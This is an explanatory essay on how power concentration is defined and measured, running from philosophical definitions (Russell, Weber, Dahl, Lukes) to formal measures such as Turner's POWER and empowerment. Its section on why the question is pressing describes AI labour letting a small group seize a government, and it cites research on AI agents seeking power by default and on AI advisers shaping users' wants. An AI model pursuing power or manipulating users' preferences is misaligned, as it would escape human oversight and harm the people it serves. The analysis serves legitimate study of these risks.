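# Constructive and Destructive Power: How Power Concentration Is Defined and Measured

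## What has to be defined before power concentration can be measured

Power concentration is a state in which a few actors hold a large share of the power in some domain, or the process that leads to it. The domain can be as small as a town council or as large as the world economy. Competition authorities look for concentration in markets, and constitutional lawyers look for it in governments. In recent years, some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that advanced AI could concentrate power more than any earlier technology did.

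Whether such a warning is right depends partly on facts and partly on what the words mean. Anyone who calls power concentrated has to specify what counts as power, which actors to compare, and how unequal the distribution must be. Imagine a country where a hundred landowners hold equal estates and a million tenants own nothing. People who agree on every fact about this country could still disagree about whether power in it is concentrated. If power means land and the comparison covers all inhabitants, about 0.01 per cent of them have all the power. If the comparison covers only the landowners, power is evenly distributed. If power means votes and every adult has one, all adults have equal power. Someone who uses "concentrated" only for rule by one person or a small clique might say that a hundred landowners are too many, whatever counts as power.

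### Power to and power over

Scholars have long disagreed about what counts as power. *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two camps. One defines power as "power over", the ability to get other people to act or to submit. This camp includes the sociologist Max Weber, who tied power to the chance of carrying out one's will against resistance, and the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom A has power over B if A can make B do something B otherwise would not do. The other camp defines power as "power to", the ability to produce an outcome. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin supports this definition by tracing the word to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". The philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1938 definition, the ability to produce intended effects, is broadly similar, and the sociologist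 G. William Domhoff still recommends it as a starting point in *Basics of Studying Power*.

A farmer who can water a dry field has power to, while a landlord who can make the farmer leave the field has power over. Some philosophers, including Amy Allen and Steven Lukes in his later work, treat power over as one variety of power to, because the landlord's ability is also an ability to produce an outcome. Pitkin thinks the two are different concepts and that a single account of both is a mistake. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are two aspects of one concept, because power to also depends on social relations. For example, the farmer can water the field only while the neighbours leave the stream alone.

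The choice between "power over" and "power to" determines what is counted. A measure of "power over" counts only the ability to get other people to act, while a measure of "power to" also counts what people can do without influencing anyone else, and may therefore rank an inventor above a police chief.

### The total and the distribution

It also matters whether everyone can gain power at once. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, collects the arguments on both sides. Power is zero-sum if any gain for one actor means an equal loss for others. The international relations theorist Robert Gilpin argued in 1975 that two states may both grow richer, but that when one becomes more powerful the other must become less so. Both sides can cite Thomas Hobbes. In *Elements of Law*, Hobbes reduced power to the excess of one man's power over another's, because he held that equal powers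 cancel out. His definition in *Leviathan*, a person's present means to obtain some future good, doesn't require anyone to lose. Read points out that even Dahl's definition leaves room for mutual gain, since a good teacher changes what pupils do and the pupils may be better off for it. In an earlier dissertation, *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), Read had argued that power could in principle rise for everybody if the word mainly means the capacity to realise one's own intentions.

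Sociologists make a related distinction. According to the encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power*, Talcott Parsons separated the power A has over B (distributive) from the power A and B have together (collective). Domhoff adds that collective power comes first, because a group that could produce nothing would have nothing worth fighting over.

Capacity can become much more concentrated even when everyone's capacity grows. Suppose five firms can each put 1,000 people to work. A new machine raises the capacity of four of them to the equivalent of 2,000 people, and that of the fifth to 100,000. The total rises from 5,000 to 108,000, and every firm can do at least twice what it could before, but the fifth firm's share rises from 20 per cent to about 93 per cent. Whether the other four have lost anything depends on what they want. All five have gained if each wants to build houses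 on its own land, but the four are now much weaker if all five are competing for the same plot or the same minister's favour.

### Holding a resource and getting a result

That calculation counts labour, which is a resource, and having a resource does not guarantee a result. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), coined the phrase "the paradox of unrealized power" for the many times the side with more money or weapons fails to get its way. He preferred to explain this by saying that the stronger side had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that its resources did not suit what it was trying to do, rather than by the common explanation that it used good resources badly. Uranium, for example, gave nobody any power before people had a use for it. Nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack, but threatening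 voters with them would not win an election for mayor of New Haven.

Baldwin therefore wanted every statement about power to specify, or at least imply, who is influencing whom and about what. Nobody can judge whether an architect has enough materials without knowing whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. Some resources, such as money and information, help in many situations. But Baldwin held that politics has no general currency that a government could exchange for whatever influence it needs, in the way that the owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory. Domhoff similarly treats wealth as a visible sign of power, not as power itself.

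The political theorist Iris Marion Young went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she regarded power as a relation that exists only in action, and rejected the idea that people hold it in larger or smaller amounts. She also thought that power in a country like the United States is widely dispersed while domination there remains tight. If that is right, a low concentration score does not prove that people are free from domination. Shares of a resource may still be worth counting, because whoever controls something others need can usually get something from them. But these shares are only evidence about power, and interpreting them requires an account of what the holder could do with the resource.

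### How unequal power is today

With those cautions, *Extreme power concentration* gives some rough figures. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the profile in 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion between them. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of a year's output), and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion, which is about 0.6 per cent of the world GDP of $110 trillion.

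The figure for countries is slightly out of date. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) charts International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts from October 2026, which put the United States at $32.64 trillion of about $128 trillion, or 25.5 per cent. The method of currency conversion changes the share by far more than this half point. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world output for the year at $126 trillion at market exchange rates and $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Purchasing power parity uses American prices as its standard, so the American total hardly changes and the American share drops to roughly 15 per cent.

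Walmart's share of world output is well below 0.6 per cent, because that figure compares its revenue with world GDP. Revenue includes the money a company pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production.

Measured concentration also depends on which actors are compared. The American quarter of world GDP belongs to hundreds of millions of people and to competing firms, and the federal government taxes only part of it. An analyst who treats each country as a single actor will therefore find much more concentration in these numbers than one who looks for individuals able to direct the money. Either way, economic resources are very unequally distributed, and no single actor has anything near most of them.

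### Why the question has become pressing

Power stays spread out partly because large undertakings need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar extends the point to coups and invasions. Their planners need many willing participants, which limits how far the plans can stray from what people will accept. Workers and soldiers can refuse to take part, and their labour is valuable to them because they can sell it and nobody can simply confiscate it. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, payments for human labour make up around half of world GDP, or some $50 trillion a year.

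It is hard to turn money into human work quickly, because people have particular skills, they object to some tasks, organisations become unwieldy beyond a certain size, and a new generation takes decades to grow up. AI labour could remove this limit. The owner of an AI system that can do the same work can run more copies of it as soon as computing capacity is available. The copies would do tasks that people might object to, unless their developers had trained them to refuse unlawful orders, as some researchers propose.

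The history of coups complicates the argument slightly, because a few soldiers can be enough to seize power. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. Forces that small can win when the rest of the army stands aside out of fear, confusion or inertia. The plotters still needed thousands of people not to intervene, and those people could have decided otherwise, a choice that an automated army would also take away.

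A lead in AI development could add to the effect. If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, each generation may speed up work on the next. The first developer to reach this point might pull far ahead of its rivals and have a larger and more capable workforce than anyone else. Inside the organisation, AI systems might replace most of the staff and leave a handful of executives or officials in charge. Counting companies or governments would not reveal this change, because far fewer people could hold power within the same number of organisations.

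More capable AI does not necessarily concentrate power. Hadshar grants that if AI made everyone able to do far more, total power would rise but its distribution could stay the same, so there might be no concentration to worry about. She worries about unequal access, because rich people and organisations can buy more computing capacity and developers already use some models that they do not release. These gaps could narrow if the feedback loop in AI research turns out to be weak, slower developers catch up, or competition keeps good models on sale to all. People who have power now, including voters, will also try to keep it if they can see what is happening.

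The loss of labour's leverage requires fewer assumptions than the other mechanism, a runaway lead. It could happen even if a dozen developers stayed level with one another, because workers whom machines can replace have less bargaining power with the machines' owners. A runaway lead also requires AI research to speed up sharply and rivals to fail to copy the results.

### A supplier that commands no one

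Almost everyone would call it concentrated power if a small group used an obedient AI workforce to seize a government. A lawful monopolist is harder to classify. Suppose a company makes the only lens good enough for a machine that every advanced chip factory needs, and a competitor would take ten years to produce a substitute. The company obeys the law, sells to every customer at a posted price, and has never told anyone what to do. It earns $10 billion a year, less than 0.01% of world GDP.

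The company's income is very small, but it has the whole market for that lens. It has not exercised power over its customers in Dahl's sense, because they buy the lens for their own reasons. But it could stop selling, and then the factories could not replace their machines or add new ones. In his later work, Lukes describes power as a potential that its holder may never use. On that view, the company has been powerful for as long as it has been the only supplier, even if its directors have never considered refusing an order.

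## Power as the ability to realise intentions

The best-known definitions of power differ on whether an actor can have power without using it, and on whether power requires a second person. For example, a supplier that has never refused an order is powerful only if an actor can have power without using it.

### Russell, Weber and Dahl

Russell, in *The Forms of Power*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects". Later writers usually change "production" to "the ability to produce". The change matters because production is an event, while an ability can go unused for years. Russell treated power as a quantity. Of two men with similar desires, one has more power if he achieves everything the other does and more. But if two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one paints good pictures while the other makes money, Russell saw no exact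 way to decide which of them has more power. He would say only that, roughly, someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few.

These effects need not involve other people. In a later chapter, *The Ethics of Power*, Russell described the love of power as a desire to affect the outer world, "whether human or non-human". An engineer who drains an uninhabited marsh therefore has power. The sociologist Dennis Wrong narrowed the definition to the capacity of some people to produce "intended and foreseen effects on others". Domhoff explains that Wrong wanted to exclude accidental success.

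Weber added resistance to the definition. He defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on (quoted in Haugaard, 2020, *The four dimensions of power*). This excludes an engineer's power over a marsh, because nobody there can resist. Domhoff's translation, "even against the resistance" of others, is less demanding, because an actor can have power without meeting opposition, provided he could overcome it. Haugaard also warns that Weber's word, *Macht*, is narrower and more coercive than the English "power", and thinks the definition has encouraged scholars to see power as malign.

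Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), added a baseline. In his definition, A has power over B only to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not have done anyway. If Dahl stood on a street corner and commanded passing drivers to keep to the right, they would all do so, but nobody would say he had power over them, because they would have kept right without the command. A policeman who directs traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers.

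Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. In his example, Jones, one of his students, has a 1 in 100 chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If Dahl only mentions the book and the chance stays at 1 in 100, his power by that means is zero. A fuller statement also covers the base of the power (the right to fail students), the means (the threat) and the scope (holiday reading). Power is hard to compare when the scopes differ. Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He knew of no valid way to say who had more power.

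Dahl's measure of power does not require intention. If a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn always makes the son go swimming instead, Dahl would say that the father has "negative power". By Russell's definition he has none, because he gets the opposite of what he intends. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, discusses a similar case, a bumbling master whose attempts to treat his slave badly always benefit the slave, and whose attempts to treat him well always harm him. The master gains power once he notices the pattern, because he can then choose whichever act has the result he wants, and the father could do the same.

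| Case | Russell | Weber | Dahl |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer drains an uninhabited marsh | Power | No power | No power |
| A policeman diverts traffic | Power | Power | Power |
| A teacher persuades a willing pupil to read a book | Power | Power only if the teacher could also overcome a refusal | Power, if the pupil would not have read it anyway |
| A father's requests always backfire | No power | No power | Negative power |
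| A soldier shoots a prisoner | Power | Power | Doubtful, since the prisoner does nothing |

### Building the definition up

A definition that keeps what is useful in all three needs an actor capable of intending. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert excludes capacities such as water's ability to dissolve sugar, because water has no intentions. The definition also needs an intention, or at least a preference. A man who attracts a thief by taking out his wallet to give alms helps cause the robbery but doesn't exercise power. An undercover officer does exercise power if he takes out his wallet in order to catch the thief.

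Some theorists restrict which outcomes count as effects of power. The philosopher Rainer Forst holds that power works only by changing the reasons on which other people think and act. If a dictator has a dissident shot, Forst would call that force and probably a sign that power has broken down. Gilabert objects that a threat to kill works only if its target believes the person making it can kill. Rulers also buy rifles and build prison cells to kill and isolate people, not only to frighten others. This objection seems right, and it is a reason to count any outcome an actor might want, including a death or a drained marsh.

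An actor may want an outcome and get it without having had anything to do with it. Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, wanted a framework for stating precisely such questions as whether a "power elite" dominates a country. His analysis ties power to getting what one wants, and its simplest form is a pair of conditionals. Write E for the outcome. An actor has power over E if:

1. E would happen if the actor wanted it, and
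2. E would not happen if the actor wanted it not to.

Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep right. He passes the first test because the drivers do keep right, but he fails the second because they would keep right even if he wanted them to keep left.

The two conditionals can also give different results in less far-fetched cases. Abizadeh adapts one from Goldman's article, in which a farmer owns a machine that can start rain but cannot stop it. On a dry day she passes both tests. On a day when it will rain anyway she passes only the first, yet Abizadeh still credits her with the power to ensure rain, because she would have used the machine if it had not been going to rain. Gilabert defines power as being able to determine voluntarily *whether* an outcome occurs, which better matches the two conditionals together. The farmer can guarantee rain on both days,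 but she controls whether it rains only on the dry one. If she needs water, the guarantee is what matters to her, but her neighbours have a reason to bargain with her only when she has control.

The political philosopher Brian Barry counted an actor as more powerful the more opposition it could overcome. A committee chair, for example, can have the office walls painted any colour while nobody else cares, but may lose the vote once someone does. An actor therefore has power over an outcome to the extent that the outcome would follow the actor's wishes, including when other people wanted something else. Power in this sense is a matter of degree, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* formalises by treating power as an ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes.

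Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, thinks most such definitions are circular. "Can" means "has the power to", so Dahl's formula amounts to saying that A has power if A has the power to get B to act. The conditionals avoid this problem because they don't use "can". But Parietti also objects that a list of conditions for saying that someone has power does not explain what power is, and this objection applies to the conditionals too. He may be right, but the conditions are enough for finding out who has power.

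### Morriss's two errors

The political theorist Peter Morriss identified two errors that this definition helps to avoid. One, the exercise fallacy, is to equate power with its exercise. In his study of New Haven, Dahl looked at whose preferences prevailed on key issues, found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that the city had no ruling elite. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision, so that it never appears in a record of decisions.

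According to *Interpersonal Power*, an encyclopedia entry, Dahl and Herbert Simon objected to inferring power from a potential that its holder might never use, and research consistently shows that people do not use all the power they have. But power can have effects while its holder does nothing. The political scientist Carl Friedrich pointed out that people often comply because they anticipate a reaction. Abizadeh describes a mafia boss whose henchmen kill a police officer without telling him, because they know he would want it. In another version, the boss is bedridden and can no longer punish anyone, but the henchmen serve him out of habit. In both versions the boss passes the conditional test, because the henchmen would have acted differently if they had thought he wanted something else.

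The other error, the vehicle fallacy, is to equate power with the means that provide it, such as money or soldiers. The political scientist Dowding replies that this is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally, against what other people have and want. This condition is demanding, and a list of bank balances does not meet it.

Morriss also distinguished ability from "ableness", which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. A pianist on a desert island without a piano has the ability to play a sonata but not the ableness. Claims about who has power today usually concern ableness, so they can become false when circumstances change, even if the actor has lost no skill or money.

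### Luck and modest wants

Some people get what they want because the world happens to suit them. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. If a small country gets its way in 80 per cent of trade disputes when it does nothing, and in 85 per cent when it lobbies, its luck is 0.80 and its decisiveness only 0.05. To judge its power, we would need to know how often it would get its way if its partners' preferences were less convenient. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) illustrates Barry's idea with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

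Dowding extended this idea to what he called systematic luck. Elections and short time horizons keep any government from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists get what they want without having to intervene. They may also be powerful, but in Dowding's view only their ability to respond to a challenge would show it.

Lukes and Haglund reject the view that capitalists are merely lucky. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business, because their investment decisions affect the economy and so the next election. People may be lucky to occupy a powerful position, but it is no accident that the position continues to exist. Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare very differently from other capitalist countries, so how much power capitalists have is partly a political choice, and calling it luck obscures this.

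Abizadeh offers a test that settles much of the dispute: whether people would still get what they wanted if their preferences changed. Suppose a waterworks needs no maintenance for a lifetime. The people it serves always get the clean water they want, but they would still get water if they came to want kombucha, so they benefit without having power. Suppose instead that a corporation will leave if its government raises taxes. The government keeps taxes low, and it would have the same reason to provide some other policy if the corporation came to prefer it. The corporation therefore has power, even if its owner never makes a threat.

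Abizadeh's case of a small businessman is harder to accept. The man cannot leave because of family responsibilities, but hundreds of similar owners can, and the government keeps taxes low for their sake. If they all came to want better schools and higher taxes to pay for them, he would too, and the government would provide both. Abizadeh counts this as power because outcomes vary with the preferences he shares with the other owners. But if he alone changed his mind, policy would stay the same. It seems better to say that the mobile owners have power as a group and that he is lucky to share their preferences. Otherwise, anyone counting who holds power would count the group's power again for every bystander who agrees with it.

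People can also get everything they want by wanting little. If power were just the number of satisfied desires, a prisoner who no longer wishes to leave the cell would have more power than a frustrated prime minister. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that people have adjusted to what they think is possible. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in India who depended entirely on men, often suffered violence, and had no sense that anyone was wronging them. The conditionals deal with these cases because they concern what would happen if the person's wants were different. The prisoner lacks the power to leave because the door would still be locked if he wanted to go. The conditionals also cover power that its holder does not want. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because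 he would have got his way if he had insisted.

### Wants shaped by other people

The conditional test works less well when someone else has shaped what a person wants. Lukes calls this kind of influence the third dimension of power. Dahl had studied who wins open conflicts, and Bachrach and Baratz added the ability to keep grievances off the agenda. Lukes argued that the most effective use of power may be to prevent grievances from arising, by influencing what people believe and want.

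Defining power as the ability to realise intentions also covers power over what other people want. If the owner of a company town also runs its newspaper and its school, the townspeople may grow up wanting what suits him. They then get what they want, so testing whether they can realise their own intentions doesn't reveal his power. The test has to be applied to the owner, who has power over their wants if they would have held different views had he wanted them to.

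Lukes's idea goes further, because he thinks people can shape others' wants without intending to. The evidence is also hard to interpret. Lukes and Haglund cite Thomas Frank's account of Kansas, where working-class voters supported candidates whose policies hurt them. Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, although the very rich gained by far the most. An observer who blames power for these votes must claim to know the voters' interests better than they do. Some voters may have understood the policies and cared more about something else. The anthropologist James Scott raised a different doubt after studying slavery, serfdom and untouchability. He concluded that subordinate people often perform consent in public and dissent in private. Where he is right, they obey out of fear, not because anyone has changed their wants.

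Recent work on AI has the same gap. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models people who take advice from an AI system. It represents Dahl's "otherwise" as what would have happened by default, and agenda control as a reduction in what the person can guarantee. It does not model the shaping of wants, which it leaves for future work. This is a serious omission for AI advisers, because a person whose adviser has changed their wants will report that the advice was good.

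### Unintended effects and divided groups

A ship's passenger who unknowingly brings a plague into port may change history more than any king. Most people would say that the passenger had an enormous impact but no power, which is consistent with defining power as the ability to realise intentions. The international relations scholars Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall object that a focus on intended effects overlooks important ways in which people lose options without anyone meaning them to.

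Many of these cases fit the definition better than the objection suggests. Abizadeh imagines a devout tyrant who cares only about following his religious adviser and never considers what his decrees do to his subjects. All the effects on them are unintended, yet he plainly has immense power over their lives. The definition captures this power because his subjects would fare differently if he did care about them. The same is true of a company that ruins a town by moving its factory to save on tax. The definition leaves out harm that the actor could not have prevented even by wanting to.

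Groups raise a different problem, because a group may not want any one thing. Suppose three ministers rank plans A, B and C. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. By two votes to one, the cabinet prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no plan that it wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied how to derive a group's preferences from those of its members. Levi (1982) reports that another economist, James Buchanan, objected. Buchanan thought it coherent to give a group preferences of its own, as if it were an organism, but inconsistent to also derive them from individual preferences.

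We can often find who holds power in such a group by looking at its members and rules. If the ministers vote sincerely between two of the plans, and then between the winner and the remaining plan, the plan introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order can get any of the three. Where an organisation has a settled procedure and its staff carry out whatever is decided, treating the decision as the organisation's intention does little harm.

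Dahl's baseline can also miss shared power. In another of Abizadeh's cases, three assassins push a car over a cliff, though any two of them would have been strong enough. Because the other two would have succeeded without him, no single assassin made a difference by the "would not otherwise" test. Abizadeh attributes to each assassin a part of the power they hold together. By contrast, a group that cannot coordinate does not yet have the power it would have if it could. Dowding warns against assuming that somebody must be stopping such a group from coordinating. Lukes and Haglund answer that somebody often is, and point to weak legal protection for American workers who try to form unions.

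### Power without a holder

The French philosopher Michel Foucault doubted that power needs a holder. He thought it works through people more than against them. In his view, surveillance and shared norms of sanity, health and sexuality shape people's characters until they supervise themselves. His best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham in which inmates behave because someone might be watching them at any moment.

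Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, try to fit this idea and Dahl's into one scheme. They define power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape actors' capacity to control their fate. It may work through dealings between actors who already exist, or it may make the actors what they are, and in either case the relation can be direct or diffuse. The combinations give four types:

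- **Compulsory power** is one actor's direct control over another, as with a gun and an order.
- **Institutional power** is indirect control, for example through rules about who may take part in a debate.
- **Structural power** lies in a direct relation that gives each side its capacities, such as the relation between employers and workers.
- **Productive power** works through systems of meaning. Nobody could be a human rights activist, for instance, before people had the idea of human rights.

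If Barnett and Duvall are right, an account based on intentions takes too much for granted. It assumes a set of actors with wants and abilities and asks which of them get their way, so it can't explain why some people are employers and others employees, or why certain wants seem natural to them. It could also mislead anyone who hopes to end domination by dispersing power. If a government breaks one large employer into fifty, the biggest employer's share falls sharply and workers gain some choice, but those who own nothing still have to work for one of the fifty.

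Gilabert, discussing Forst, argues that structures can help to explain who has power without having any themselves. A system of property rights has no intentions and so holds no power, but it helps to explain why capitalists have a strong bargaining position and why the right to form a union matters so much to workers. Barnett and Duvall do not regard their four types of power as competing, and Haugaard thinks that looking for the best general definition of power is like looking for the best carpenter's tool. The intention-based definition is suited to identifying who could decide to do something, but it does not cover domination that nobody directs.

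### Whether the amount of power is fixed

Hobbes's two accounts of power seem to conflict on whether one person's gain must be another's loss. Read thinks this was deliberate, and that the neutral definition in *Leviathan* prepares readers for a shock when they see what happens to people who pursue good things amid scarcity, with little trust and no enforceable law. On this interpretation, power is zero-sum because of those circumstances, and might become less so once a state keeps the peace.

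Others have treated power as a fixed sum from the start. Benedict Anderson found a belief in old Javanese thought that the universe contains a constant quantity of power. Machiavelli thought the Roman Senate and people could both gain power only by conquering someone else. The political scientist William Riker admitted that opponents in a democracy have common advantages, but ignored them because this made it easier to study how to win. Read finds a similar assumption in the debate that followed Dahl, where researchers took what B would "otherwise do" to be whatever B prefers, or what is in B's interest, so they came to recognise power only where B loses.

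Parsons compared power to money. Both are means of getting things done, and just as banks can expand the supply of money by lending, leaders whom people trust can expand a society's capacity to act. Critics complained that he mostly treated conflict as unimportant. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, defined power as a group's ability to act in concert. This power disappears when the group's members drift apart, without passing to anyone else. Read regards both theories as insightful but flawed.

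The conditional definition shows why both sides are partly right. Two people cannot both be able to settle the same yes-or-no question whatever the other wants, because they might want opposite answers. One person can therefore gain complete power over a contested question only if nobody else has it. But the number of things people are able to do is not fixed. Two towns on opposite banks of a river can both gain the power to cross it by building a bridge together, although neither can gain sole power to set the toll unless the other gives up its say.

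## Measuring what an actor can bring about

Goldman's two conditionals determine whether an actor has power over one outcome. Most actors have power over some outcomes and not others, so comparing two actors requires combining many such results. Decision theory and AI research offer three main ways to do this, and they can give different answers even in a very simple case.

Suppose a town has room for only one of eight proposed projects, which include a port and a school. Actor 1 can secure any one of four particular projects with certainty but can do nothing to bring about the other four. Actor 2 can try for any one of the eight and succeeds half the time. If the attempt fails, no project goes ahead and the status quo remains. Each actor must choose one project to pursue, and we consider them separately, so neither interferes with the other. Which has more power?

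### Inclusion

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an actor's position by the lotteries it can produce. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, such as a 50 per cent chance that a port is built and a 50 per cent chance that nothing changes. A strategy specifies what the actor will do at every choice it might face, so each strategy produces one lottery. Actor 1 has at least as much power as actor 2 if it can produce every lottery that actor 2 can, and strictly more if it can also produce others.

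Survival is a simple example. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so, with a little idealisation, its set contains the one lottery that would remain if it were destroyed, along with many others. Free information also never shrinks the set, because the agent can ignore it.

Inclusion requires no assumption about what the actor wants, because the larger set always offers something at least as good. But inclusion ranks very few pairs of sets. In the town, none of actor 1's lotteries leaves any chance of the status quo, while all of actor 2's leave a chance of one half, so the sets share no lotteries and neither includes the other. Tarsney's looser version allows relabelling, so that a choice between a port and a school counts the same as a choice between a railway and a park. It can't rank these two actors either, because only actor 1 can make a result certain and only actor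 2 has a chance of reaching all eight projects.

Tarsney proves that some gaps of this kind are unavoidable. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, but an example with four shows why. In one position, an actor can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Someone who only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, which can rule it out. Someone who only wants to bring about one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. No ranking of these positions can predict which one an agent will choose if we know nothing about its goals, so a complete ranking has to assume something about them.

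Inclusion works best for the most extreme concentrations of power, because an actor who could bring about any outcome with certainty would have a set that includes everyone else's.

### Average success over many goals

The obvious way to get a complete ranking is to assume a range of goals and take an average. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this for a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states and each action moves it to another state with known probabilities. They represent a goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is:

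POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

The symbols mean the following:

- **s** is the present state.
- **R** is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for the present state. The formula subtracts it because the actor can no longer change where it is.
- **γ** is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now.
- **V(s)** is the largest discounted total of rewards that the actor can expect from s if it acts in the best possible way for R.
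- **E** is the average over reward functions, drawn from a probability distribution that the analyst chooses.
- **(1 − γ) / γ** turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the analyst draws each state's reward independently and evenly between 0 and 1. An actor in a dead end gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. An actor that can settle in the better of two states gets the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. If a very patient actor can stay in one state but can visit the other only every second step, its POWER is about 0.58.

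Average success is a special case of this formula in which each goal gives a reward of 1 to one project and 0 to everything else, and all eight goals are equally likely. Actor 1 always achieves four of the goals and never achieves the other four, while Actor 2 achieves each of the eight half the time, so both average 0.5.

Other distributions of goals break the tie. If we draw rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 for the eight projects and the status quo, actor 1 can take the best of four draws, worth 0.80 on average. Actor 2 gets the best of eight draws half the time (0.89 on average) and the status quo the other half (0.50), for an average of 0.69. Actor 2 scores lower because the best of eight draws is only slightly better than the best of four, which doesn't make up for failing half the time. But if people wanted only the four projects that actor 1 cannot deliver, actor 2 would score 0.5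 and actor 1 would score 0.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. For example, a distribution that rewards only being switched off gives the off state the most POWER. They therefore consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If one state offers a copy of every option available at another, plus others, then at least as many reassignments give it more POWER than the other state as give it less. Neither actor in the town has a copy of the other's options, so this result doesn't rank them.

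V(s) also assumes that the actor finds the best course of action. Any reader could buy next week's winning lottery ticket by making the right choices, but nobody would say that readers have the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the best course of action with the best one the actor knows about, so an actor can gain power just by learning.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that does without goals. They called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction that Polani wrote with Salge and Glackin, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is a term from communication theory for the most information that a line can carry. Here the action is the message, the world is a noisy line, and the later state is what arrives:

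empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is an action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state at some later time, and p(a) is the probability that the actor chooses action a. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the action. The difference between the two is the mutual information, I(A; S′), which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero if actions change nothing, and log₂ N bits if the actor can put the world into any one of N distinguishable states.

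Taking the maximum matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) has an example in which 99 of 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the actor picked all 100 equally often, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits. If it picked the action with the different effect half the time, the mutual information would be 1 bit, which is the correct value for an actor with two distinct options.

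In the town, actor 1 does best by choosing its four projects equally often. The uncertainty about the result is then 2 bits, and knowing the choice removes all of it, so actor 1's empowerment is 2 bits. If actor 2 chooses its eight targets equally often, the status quo has a probability of 1/2 and each project has a probability of 1/16, so the uncertainty is 2.5 bits. Someone who knows the target still doesn't know whether the attempt will succeed, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Actor 2's empowerment is therefore 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits.

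### Why the results differ

| Measure | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Four projects, each certain | Eight projects, each with a chance of 1/2 | No ranking |
| Average success over the eight goals | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | Actor 1 has more |

Inclusion ranks two actors only if one is at least as well placed as the other for every purpose. Each of these actors is better placed for some purposes, so inclusion does not rank them. Average success weights range and reliability equally, so an actor that always achieves half the goals scores the same as one that achieves every goal half the time. Empowerment gives reliability more weight. Doubling the number of options from four to eight adds only one bit, but halving the success rate halves the three bits that actor 2 would otherwise have.

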